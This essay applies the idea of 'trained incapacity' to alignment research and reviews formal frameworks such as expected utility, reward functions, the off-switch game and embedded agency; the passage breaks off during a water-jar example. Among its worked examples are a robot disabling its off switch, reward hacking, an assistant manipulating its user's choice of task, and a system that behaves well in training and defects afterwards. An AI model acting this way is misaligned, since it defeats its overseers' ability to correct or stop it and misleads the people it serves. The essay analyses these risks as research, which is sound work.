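# How formal training shapes which AI risks researchers can perceive

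## Trained incapacity: how a skill can hide a problem

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Much of its mathematics comes from older subjects: decision theory, which studies how to choose under uncertainty; reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical scores; and statistics. Each supplies a formal framework, a set of mathematical objects and assumptions for stating problems. Many researchers learn to think in such a framework before they work on AI risks.

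Formal training lets a researcher say exactly what a system should achieve, and sometimes prove whether it will. But the same training may also make some failure modes (distinct ways in which a system can cause harm or fail its purpose) harder to notice for the people whose job is to look for them. Social theorists have long called this condition trained incapacity, meaning that a skill or habit acquired by training hides something its holder would otherwise notice.

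The term "trained incapacity" applies only when people's training makes them miss a problem they would otherwise notice. This is hard to show, and the writers who made the phrase famous mostly did not try.

### From Veblen's businessmen to Kahn's experts

The phrase "trained incapacity" comes from the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who used it in 1914 in *The Instinct of Workmanship and the State of the Industrial Arts*, writing about the owners of large industrial firms. Veblen argued that as these firms grew, the owners left the daily running of the plant to others and spent their own time on buying, selling and finance. Over the years, this made them steadily worse at judging technical questions, but as owners they still had the final say. Some sensed the trouble and hired "efficiency engineers". Veblen thought these experts were really accountants who judged efficiency by net gain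 in money, the same habit of valuation that had caused the trouble.

For a time it was unclear whether Veblen had written the phrase "trained incapacity". Kenneth Burke, the literary critic who did most to spread it, admitted in a 1946 letter that he had looked for it again in Veblen's books and could not find it. In a 1983 interview he wondered whether he had taken it from the essayist Randolph Bourne instead. In 2003 the sociologist Robert Stallings challenged anyone to find it in Veblen's published works. Wais's *Trained Incapacity* locates it on page 347 of Veblen's 1914 book, where John Gagnon had found it after members of a Burke discussion list talked about its supposed absence. Wais says Stallings made his challenge in an address to the American Sociological Association, but the article's own list of works cited gives a newsletter column, and the USC Price School profile *Robert A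 Stallings* lists a presidency of a different body, the International Sociological Association's Research Committee on Disasters. Veblen certainly used the phrase. An earlier user might still turn up, but Wais reports none, and the case for Bourne rests on Burke's uncertain memory.

When Veblen introduced the phrase on page 347, he was explaining why owners, workmen and financiers keep getting in one another's way. He wrote that trained incapacity is part of the reason, but perhaps not the chief part. He leaned towards its main rival explanation, that the larger cause may be "an habitual, and conventionally rightful, disregard of other than pecuniary considerations". (Wais's transcription has "righteous" for "rightful", which makes the owners sound pious. Veblen's word means only that they were within their accepted rights.)

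Wais treats the incapacity and the disregard as two aspects of the same thing, since a fixed attention to money leads to both. They may well share an origin, but they call for different remedies. An owner who cannot see that his cost-cutting will disrupt the factories down the line needs somebody to explain how the factories depend on each other, whereas the law has to change to stop one who sees the disruption coming and has every legal right to go ahead. Anybody who wants to prevent the damage therefore has to find out which problem an owner has. Veblen could leave that open because he cared about the effect on standards of workmanship, which he thought would be much the same in either case.

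Veblen also predicted that a trained inability to see past money would explain more of businessmen's conduct than of workmen's, because businessmen's daily work holds them more strictly to money values. He expected it to explain even more among people who deal only in finance. He offered no measurements, but a testable version of the idea would likewise predict that heavier training produces a larger blind spot.

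Burke adopted the phrase in *Permanence and Change* (1935) and defined it as the state "whereby one's very abilities can function as blindnesses". His example has become better known than Veblen's example of the owners. A farmer trains chickens to come for food when he rings a bell. One day he rings the same bell to call them for punishment, and they come running. They come because they have learned the signal well, and those that learned it best reach him first. Burke saw no need to say that the chickens were refusing to face reality or looking for an escape.

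Veblen had applied the idea mostly to business. Burke thought it applied to everyone, and wrote that "a way of seeing is also a way of not seeing". That is surely right, but if every way of seeing hides something, then pointing out that a framework hides something is not an objection to it. A critic has to say what it hides, from whom, and whether the hidden thing matters.

Burke's remedy was "perspective by incongruity", which is also the title of the book's second part in the University of California Press edition. The method is to take a word out of its usual context and put it where it seems not to belong, so that the habitual use becomes visible. "Trained incapacity" is an example, since most people expect training to go with capacity. One could call the method an early self-check, a procedure by which researchers look for what their own framework leaves out. But Burke proposed it as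 a critic and did not test whether people who use it notice more.

The sociologist Robert Merton applied the idea to officials in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). He borrows Burke's chickens, which the bell now summons to have their heads cut off, and adds a condition that Burke had left in the background. When circumstances change, a response that used to work becomes the wrong one, and the person who has practised it most may be the slowest to drop it. On this account, the chickens' training was sound when they received it, because the bell did mean food for as long as the farmer kept to his routine. A long record of success, the usual reason for trusting an expert, therefore gives much less assurance once the situation has changed in a way that the record doesn't cover.

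A later variant came from Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation. Kahn, in *The Expert and Educated Incapacity*, describes a learned inability "to understand or even perceive a problem, much less a solution". The more expert people are, he argues, the less likely they are to see a solution that lies outside the framework in which they learned to think, and an amateur may see it first. Kahn expressly does not object to the training. Society needs the skills, and narrowness is part of what they cost. (He also credits Veblen with a point about engineers and sociologists, whereas the 1914 passage concerns businessmen and workmen.)

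Kahn's own example shows that educated incapacity and reasonable caution look alike from outside. He says that sensible people prefer a trained doctor to an untrained one, but that the medical profession is often the last to accept a new cure that contradicts accepted concepts. He may be right, but plenty of such cures do not work, and a profession that is slow to accept all of them will also be slow to accept the good ones. Kahn finds educated incapacity chiefly in the psychology, sociology and history departments of leading American universities, whose members he thinks are out of touch on welfare, race and national security. There he is applying the term to people because they disagree with him, and anyone who applies it to AI researchers risks doing the same.

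### Omission, neglect and disregard

Veblen's contrast between incapacity and disregard is a good start, but "incapacity" still covers two situations that differ in practice. One is omission, where the framework as used has no term for a failure, so its users cannot state the failure within it. For example, a family compares two houses using a spreadsheet with rows for price, taxes and repairs, all in money. The cheaper house is an hour further from work, but no row counts the ten extra hours a week that somebody will spend in a car, so the cheaper house wins. The family could add a row for hours. Until they do, filling in the existing rows more carefully won't help.

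Suppose instead that the roof is rotten. The sheet has a row for repairs, but the family enters zero without checking the roof. This is neglect, where users could describe a failure within their framework but don't look for it.

In another version of the case, a surveyor goes up the ladder and reports the rot. The family understands the report but buys the house anyway because the seller wants an answer by Friday. This is disregard, which means that people know of the failure but set it aside because of incentives, authority or priorities.

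Trained incapacity can explain omission and neglect if training kept people from adding the row or climbing the ladder. It doesn't explain disregard, which needs different remedies. The family whose spreadsheet had the wrong rows needs a new row, or advice from somebody who doesn't use spreadsheets. A checklist might be enough for the family that typed a zero. These remedies wouldn't help the family that disregarded the surveyor's report. That family needs a later deadline or a lender who refuses the loan.

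The three cases also tend to leave different evidence. After an omission, an investigator finds no mention of the danger in the working calculations. After neglect, the investigator usually finds a blank, a default value or a test that nobody ran. After disregard, the investigator finds a warning, often dated and signed.

In real cases the line between disregard and neglect blurs, as Veblen's word "habitual" suggests. People who set a consideration aside every day for years may stop noticing that they are doing it, and their disregard then becomes neglect. Something similar can happen between generations. The people who build a framework may leave something out on purpose, to keep the mathematics manageable, and say so, but their students may learn the equations and forget the warning. Whether an omission counts as disregard or neglect can therefore depend on whose knowledge one is asking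 about, and when.

### Philip Agre's account of his own training

Philip Agre described his own blind spots, whereas Veblen, Burke, Merton and Kahn all described other people's. He earned a doctorate in computer science in 1988 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he worked in the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) looks back on how his computer science training had shaped what he could read and think.

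Agre had started university young, as a mathematical prodigy, and reached graduate school knowing little besides mathematics and computers. He took a year off to educate himself, but he still could not find an original thesis topic afterwards, because every subject he tried seemed to reduce to a few technical solutions that other people had already worked out. One subject was concept learning, in which a program infers a general idea from examples. Shown a red cube and a blue cube, it might settle on "cube". One can arrange all the possible definitions by generality in a lattice, a structure in which any two definitions have a nearest common generalisation above them and a nearest common specialisation below. The program learns by moving up and down the lattice as examples arrive. Agre kept returning to this idea and could see no alternative. Fifteen years later he still thought it inescapable,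 but only for somebody who already held the field's assumptions about what concepts, evidence and learning are.

Books from outside the field might have loosened those assumptions, but Agre could not read them above a popular level. He read every text as a description of how some mechanism works, so texts that were doing something else seemed mystical or unclear. By Agre's account, his training had taught him to see language as either formally precise or hopelessly vague, and to see his task as turning the vague kind into the precise kind.

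He also explains how a whole field can come to share such a habit. The word "planning" had two meanings in the AI of the time. In a program, a plan was a data structure, a sort of small program that the system builds first and then carries out. In talk about people, planning could mean any order or purpose in what they do. A critic who said that people do not get through the day by executing plans was denying the narrow claim. AI researchers thought the critic meant that human behaviour had no order at all, found this barely intelligible, and asked for a program that did better. Agre came to regard this reasonable-sounding request as a trap, because it required critics to state their disagreement in the language they disagreed with. This is a case of omission, in the sense used above, because the framework has no term for the objection, and the field's rules of debate also discourage anybody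 from adding one.

He found his way out slowly. He began filling notebooks with minute accounts of everyday chores, such as the moment in washing up when the cutlery slides towards the waste disposal unit. He named the recurring features of these episodes (small repeated troubles were "hassles") and found that once he had a name for something, he noticed it everywhere. This complicates the picture, because a new vocabulary helped him notice things in much the same way as an old one had kept him from noticing them. Later, on the advice of critics of AI such as Hubert Dreyfus and Lucy Suchman, he read philosophy and sociology. At some point he stopped translating the books into mechanisms and tried to learn their languages as they stood. Michel Foucault's *The Archaeology of Knowledge* finally let him examine his own habits. He thinks it worked because its highly structured style was close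 enough to technical thinking for him to grasp.

Agre also tried to build the alternative with his fellow student David Chapman. Their program Pengi played a video game by improvising instead of making a plan and executing it. Agre later found that the design repeated some of the old confusions. Pengi had an overhead view of its world, like the diagrams in AI papers, and had no body and so no real place in the scene. It could track an object only by following it across the screen. Agre had known about the blind spot and spent years working on it, but it still found its way into the design.

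That experience shaped Agre's proposal for a "critical technical practice". He had given up on replacing AI's foundations wholesale. He wanted researchers to keep building systems while studying the history and language of their field, and to treat a stubborn technical difficulty as a possible symptom of a confused idea. He advised critics who think an assumption is mistaken to work out what practical trouble it should cause, then look for that trouble in the systems people build. This advice is sound, but it leaves out the possibility that the critic is wrong. If the trouble does not appear, Agre suggests asking why people have overlooked it, and he lists places where it might have gone unnoticed.

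Opinions on the success of Agre's programme are mixed. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis 2025, first published in 2014) credits Agre with exposing philosophical commitments that AI researchers had not known they held, but argues that the technical side reached a dead end. Agre drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who described human existence as open-ended, and Masis argues that nobody can program such an existence without turning it back into a mechanism.

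Agre's testimony can show that such an incapacity is possible, and it describes in detail how it might develop, which is more than Veblen or Kahn provide. But one man's account can't show how common the condition is, or even that training caused it in his own case. Agre says that his lack of a liberal education was half of the problem. A psychologist had identified him as a mathematical prodigy when he was a boy, so he may have thought this way before he was trained. Many people who have never programmed also find Heidegger too difficult. Finally, the account is retrospective and comes from someone who left the field, and people who stayed and didn't feel constricted have little reason to write a memoir about it.

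Agre himself provides some of the evidence against a strong reading. Other AI researchers, among them Rodney Brooks, were exploring broadly similar ideas in the mid-1980s with much less philosophy behind them, so the training cannot have kept everyone from those ideas. Agre also notes that he and Chapman became popular partly because military strategy shifted towards autonomous battlefield robots, which has more to do with funding than perception. Finally, he had trouble seeing an alternative theory of human activity, and his account doesn't address whether the same habits would also hide a danger.

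### What would count against the idea

The claim that experts are blind to a problem is hard to disprove, because people who believe it can treat each expert's denial as further evidence of blindness. Anyone making the claim needs to say in advance what evidence would count against it.

It would count against the thesis if people with and without the training missed the same failures. Those failures might be hard for anybody to see, or nobody might have had occasion to look, but the training would not have hidden anything that trained people would otherwise have noticed. If trained people missed more, that would support the thesis without proving it, because people choose their training, and those who choose mathematics may already differ in what they notice. Stronger evidence would come from following the same people before and after they train, or from teaching a framework to some people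 at random and not to others. Evidence of Veblen's gradient would also help, if blind spots grew with the amount of training among people who were otherwise alike.

Trained incapacity also fails to explain a disaster if the experts saw the danger and somebody overruled them. The problem then is disregard, and teaching the experts a second framework would not have changed the outcome. A warning written down before the disaster is much better evidence of what the experts saw than anyone's later account. Afterwards, many people remember having had doubts, and others have a motive to say that nobody could have known.

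## What the mathematics of alignment describes and leaves out

A formal framework lists its assumptions, so anyone can check what it leaves out. Its users don't necessarily overlook those things, because people can work with a simplified model every day and still remember what it simplifies. But if training in a framework does hide dangers, they are probably dangers that its assumptions exclude. Much of alignment theory rests on four frameworks, all of which have also helped researchers find dangers.

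### The expected-utility maximiser

In decision theory, each action *a* that an agent could take gives every possible outcome *x* some probability, and a utility function *u* gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,u(x)$$

A 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 5. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, uses the same agent, except that *u* scores whole sequences of events.

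The expected-utility formula let researchers see why a machine might resist being switched off. Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it doesn't. It succeeds 90 times in 100, because people sometimes switch it off on the way. If it disables the switch before setting out, it succeeds 99 times in 100. The utility function doesn't include survival, but disabling the switch raises expected utility from 0.90 to 0.99. Steve Omohundro made the general argument in 2008. The example shows that a machine that maximises expected utility can have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, contrary to what others have replied.

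The formula also assumes a single agent and treats everyone else as part of the probabilities. The utility function comes from outside and stays fixed. The agent is assumed to be able to compute the whole sum, which *Math for AI safety* counts as a serious drawback because the number of possible courses of events is exponentially large. The agent can also compare any two outcomes, a long-disputed assumption.

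Many alignment researchers have argued that an advanced AI would maximise expected utility. They reason that an agent which does not will sometimes pick a plan that is worse by its own standards than another it could have had, and that a capable AI would not do so. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, appeals to "a large family of coherence theorems" in support. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the commonly cited theorems and found that none of them establishes that agents which do not maximise expected utility will pick such plans.

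The best known is the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
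- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers.
- **Continuity:** no outcome is so good or so bad that a change in the probabilities cannot offset it.

The theorem does not cover self-defeating plans. Dutch book arguments do, by showing how a bettor with inconsistent beliefs can be made to lose for certain, but they constrain beliefs and not preferences. The complete class theorem also covers such plans, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

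Thornley doubts the completeness condition. Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. The standard objection is that such a person can lose money. They might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. They can follow a rule of never taking an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this rule prevents the loss without ever requiring a choice the agent dislikes, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and reason backwards from them.

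Some people still defend coherence arguments. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title plainly wrong and asks for a stronger case against completeness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the more modest claim, against an earlier critic, that coherence pushes AI systems towards pursuing goals. Some of the disagreement is about the word "theorem", but *Why Not Subagents?*, which starts from the same theorems, accepts the substance of Thornley's point that an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy, need not be making a mistake. Whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences is therefore an empirical question. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applies the definitions to language models by eliciting their preferences and fitting utilities to them.

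Thornley says that the error went uncorrected for more than a decade, though anyone could have found it by reading the theorems. That looks like neglect, since completeness is a stated condition of the most famous theorem. It is less clear that mathematical training caused the neglect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many decision theorists already denied that rationality requires complete preferences. Those who had studied the subject most closely were therefore among the most likely to notice the error, which is the opposite of what Veblen's gradient predicts.

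### A score for every step

Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function *R*. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the world got there. A history of states and actions is worth the sum of its rewards, and the agent looks for the way of acting with the highest expected sum:

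$$U=\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)$$

Because somebody has to write down *R*, or have a program learn it, researchers can study what happens when *R* is slightly wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine reward functions that mix up what people want for its own sake with what they want as a step towards something else. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a large reward for a clean floor and a small one for filling its bucket, because its designer knows that a full bucket usually comes before a clean floor. If the robot can fill and empty the bucket all day, the small rewards may add up to more than the large one. Marklund and colleagues construct a simple case in which even a slight mixture of this kind leads to very poor results by the true reward function. The framework is well suited to finding this sort of reward hacking, because it lets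 them compare the two functions exactly. (Whether trained systems come to seek reward is a separate dispute.)

Promises are harder to represent. Suppose a person ends up with ten pounds in her pocket in two histories, but in one she has promised the money to a friend. If the state records only where the money is, no reward function of this form can distinguish the histories. The designer can add promises to the state, but has to think of doing so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give promises as one example of what reward functions cannot easily express. Another is a choice between goods so different that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. A reward function gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

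Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the wider criticism that most alignment work accepts some combination of four ideas: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. People form preferences from values and reasons, and revise them, but this work tends to treat preferences as fixed, complete, and independent of context and of other people. An AI that has learned only what somebody chose, and not why, will have trouble predicting what they would want in a new situation.

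Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise adding up rewards across tasks, but they also use that sum to show how an assistant could have an incentive to manipulate its user. Suppose the assistant's reward depends on the task its user has set, and it adds up rewards across tasks. If a finished shopping list earns 9 and a finished tax return earns 4, the assistant gains 5 by persuading the user to set the shopping list instead of the tax return.

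Defenders of the framework usually reply that it is more flexible than it looks. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximising reward. A utility function over whole histories can also take account of promises. But with no limits on its form, such a function can fit any behaviour by giving 1 to exactly what a person did and 0 to everything else, and then it predicts nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that reward functions are useful because they are compact. They also accept that globally coherent agents might be made safe, and that nobody yet knows how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale. Most of the replacements they suggest for reward functions are formal too, such as rewards with several components and logics that describe events over time. They have found an omission in the framework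 as people use it, and more mathematics could repair much of it.

### A machine that doesn't know what people want

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a machine that is unsure of its reward function can replace all the possible functions with their average and behave exactly as before, so long as it cannot learn more about which one is right. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) observed in *The Off-Switch Game* that an off switch breaks this condition, because a person who reaches for the switch gives the machine evidence that it has misjudged what they want.

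Their model is an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them exactly. The robot has a plan worth *U* to the person, and it knows only how probable different values of *U* are. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. If π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

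$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Carrying it out at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. A rational person would allow the good version and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and Δ is 7 − 1 = 6. But if the robot assumes the person chooses at random and stops the plan half the time, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot does better to bypass the switch. A robot that is certain of *U* also learns nothing from the person's choice and can lose value if they make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational person, the robot never loses by waiting and strictly gains whenever it thinks the plan might be either good or bad.

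This model identifies a feature that could remove the danger shown in the coffee robot example, but the result depends on the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. It also notes that the model assumes the person and the robot start from the same probabilities, which may not be true in practice. *The Off-Switch Game* also makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

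Others have changed the form of the utility function instead. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a machine that is both useful and willing to be shut down is hard to build partly because the value of shutdown and the value of the task are added into one number. It proposes a lexicographic utility, a list of scores in order of priority, in which a lower score matters only when the higher ones are tied.

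### Training data and the world

Statistical learning starts from examples. Cases in the world follow some distribution *P*, and a designer has a sample of *n* of them, each an input *x* with a correct answer *y*. A model *f* has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the sample, in the hope that the average will also be low in the world:

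$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\quad\text{as a stand-in for}\quad \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Because the two sides are separate, researchers can ask where they differ. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses a standard division of the remaining error into three parts. The available models may be unable to represent the best answer, the sample may differ from the world, and the training procedure may stop before it finds the best parameters. The difference between sample and world leads to misgeneralisation, where a model does well on familiar cases but fails on new ones. For example, a program trained to recognise insects from nature photographs may learn to look for leaves, and then fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background. Testing it on more nature photographs would not reveal the problem,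 because they contain leaves too.

The basic version also assumes that the world doesn't change while the model learns about it. But a recommendation system changes what its users like, and therefore changes the data it later receives. This effect of using a model on the thing it describes is called performativity. Maier and colleagues explain the effect but tell readers they are keeping to the static version "for simplicity", because they consider the research on performativity too preliminary to build on. The danger described earlier arises if people later learn the formula without this caveat.

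Averages can also conceal a single disastrous mistake. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a system that pretends to be well behaved during training and stops when it can. Its average loss could be excellent, since the one error that matters would come after training, at the most damaging moment. Researchers can write down a worst-case loss as easily as an average one, so overlooking such an error would be neglect. Measuring the worst case is hard, because no ordinary amount of testing can rule out a failure that happens only after the tests end.

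### Ten faithful AIs

In their usual forms, all four frameworks concern one system at a time. A small invented example shows what this can hide.

Ten people each own an AI, and each AI can use a shared resource once. One use earns the AI's owner 10 and costs every one of the ten owners 2, including its own. If *x* is 1 for an AI that uses the resource and 0 for one that doesn't, owner *i* ends up with

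$$10x_i-2(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{10})$$

An AI's owner is 10 − 2 = 8 better off if the AI uses the resource, whatever the other nine AIs do. The owner ends at 8 instead of 0 if the others all abstain, and at −10 instead of −18 if they all use it. So ten faithful AIs all use the resource, and every owner ends at 10 − 20 = −10. Every owner would have ended at 0 if all ten had abstained.

If the AIs are tested one at a time, each passes, because it has understood its owner's preferences and acted on them correctly. An AI that abstained would fail, because it would have left its owner 8 worse off. Off switches don't help either, because even an owner who understands the whole situation would be worse off stopping their own AI while the other nine carry on. The result also depends on the number of owners, which a test of a single AI leaves out. With four owners instead of ten, the same AIs following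 the same rule would leave everybody at plus 2.

Mathematics can describe all of this. Game theory has studied such situations for decades, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their model to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-person case in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A researcher who tests AIs only one at a time has the tools to state the problem but neglects to use them. This example doesn't establish how many researchers do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list a second human among the complications they leave for future work.

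They also suggest that, at the extreme, the human in their game could represent the whole human race and the robot all AI systems together. The ten-owner problem then disappears, because the combined plan is worth −100 and the combined human presses the switch. But in the example nobody has a switch that stops all ten AIs. Merging the owners into one person assumes that they have already solved the problem of acting together.

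### When people lose the means to object

The ten owners at least keep their votes and their money, and could agree to limit the AIs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which people would lose those means too. Economies and governments serve people partly because voters and customers insist on it, but also because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, much of that income would stop reaching ordinary people. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens productive or content, as is the case in some oil-rich states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if the machines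 never plotted against people and every AI did what its operators asked.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedies might fail. The state could tax AI profits and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them. Aligning individual systems would therefore not be enough, so they call for research into "ecosystem alignment", which covers whole societies of people and machines.

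Existing mathematics describes only part of gradual loss of control. Game theory can model firms that replace workers because their competitors do, so researchers who ignored that pressure would be neglecting something they could model. But Kulveit and colleagues say that a key part of the challenge is to clarify what it would even mean for large, complex systems to serve people's interests. Until somebody works that out, no formula has a term for systems ceasing to serve those interests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does include gradual loss of control in its classification of risks, as an unintentional, non-linear process involving many agents. Such a classification can record a danger before researchers have a model of it.

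Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the story leaves out how people would respond. In it, feedback always makes matters worse and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas the history of technology is full of conflict and reversals. Jedlička attributes this to Kulveit and colleagues' choice of a theory of interacting systems, which makes conflict and individual action hard to see. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail. But the single-system test would miss the process whether or not people eventually stopped it. The objection also illustrates Burke's point, because a social theory brought in to cover what the mathematics omits has omissions of its own.

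Some of the people who gave early warnings had also worked on the formal models. Kulveit and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with a related scenario in 2019, and Andrew Critch and David Krueger with a 2020 report that urged researchers to consider the side effects of many interacting AI systems. In 2023 Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and gradually stop serving people. Russell also co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, and working on its model of one person and one robot evidently did not stop him from thinking about risks that involve many people and many machines.

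### Where to draw the box

Sociologists and computer scientists have described such gaps more generally. In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues set out five "abstraction traps" for researchers who work on fairness in machine learning, and Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, applied them to AI safety:

- **Framing:** the model leaves out part of the system that matters.
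- **Portability:** people reuse a solution in a setting it does not suit.
- **Formalism:** the mathematics misses something important about the human context, such as whether a procedure was fair.
- **Ripple effect:** people fail to see how a technology changes the society around it.
- **Solutionism:** people assume that technology alone can solve a social or political problem.

A test that includes only one owner and one AI falls into the framing trap. Andrus and colleagues give AI safety researchers some credit for asking where a system's objective comes from, since most engineers take it as given. They are more critical of how the field treats ripple effects, which they think it considers only "in a narrowly formal manner". As an example of this general habit, they say that most technical researchers working on self-driving cars treat changes in traffic and roads as further features to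 model, without asking whether such cars should dominate transport.

Andrus and colleagues also accept that technical work will always need abstractions. The list of traps can therefore guide a search for important omissions, but someone still has to show that a particular model has one. Andrus and colleagues have not shown that mathematical training is what keeps researchers from looking.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, offer a different explanation for why researchers neglect social harms. They find that people in AI safety often define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, which makes work on bias, privacy or the concentration of power seem marginal, although it also aims to prevent harm from AI. The boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with and who counts as an expert. If this explanation is right, teaching researchers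 less mathematics would not reduce the neglect, and a philosopher who joined the field would come to neglect social harms too.

### How formal researchers found a gap of their own

*Embedded Agency* is good evidence that a formal framework can help its users notice what it leaves out. Demski and Garrabrant wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for mathematical work on alignment. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, which can be defined in one line but which no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

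Because the definition is so exact, Demski and Garrabrant could list its assumptions. They compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways: she has no screen or controller separating her from the world, she is smaller than the world and so cannot hold an accurate model of all of it, she can think about and alter herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else. From these differences, Demski and Garrabrant derive four research problems about how such an agent can make decisions, model the world, trust its successors, and keep its own parts from working against it.

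The expected-utility formula breaks down for Emmy. It uses *P*(*x* | *a*), the probability of an outcome given an action, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. Suppose Emmy can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. The probability that she takes the five is then zero, so to work out what would have happened if she had, she must divide zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant show which term fails and why, whereas an informal critic might say only that real agents are part of their world.

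They say they are mostly not linking these puzzles directly to particular AI failures, and that they aim to replace basic concepts that seem to be wrong. They also recommend curiosity, partly because it encourages "re-checking assumptions and attending to blind spots". But they are two people who went looking for gaps, with no comparison group, and the gaps they found were close to the mathematics. Their four problems concern how an agent reasons and stays coherent, so they don't naturally cover risks such as a government that no longer needs its taxpayers.

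Later researchers have built on the list. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most obvious repair to AIXI, which is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else. People had usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea to worlds with many learning agents. Its embedded agents treat their own choices as evidence about what the rest of the world will do, which allows forms of cooperation that other decision theories rule out. If the ten AIs were near-copies and reasoned like this, each would expect the other nine to do whatever it did. Each would then compare −10 with 0 and leave the resource alone.

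## Does training change what experts notice? Experiments and surveys

The clearest test of whether a framework makes people miss things would be to teach it to a randomly chosen group. No published experiment appears to have done this with alignment researchers. Psychologists have run such experiments with arithmetic puzzles, and have compared experts with novices in chess, medicine and forensic work. Economists have studied for decades whether economics courses change their students. Surveys of AI researchers are more directly relevant, but they provide much weaker evidence about cause.

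### Water jars and chess problems

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out water with imaginary jars. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe one of his problems. Jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice:

$$B-A-2C=127-21-6=100$$

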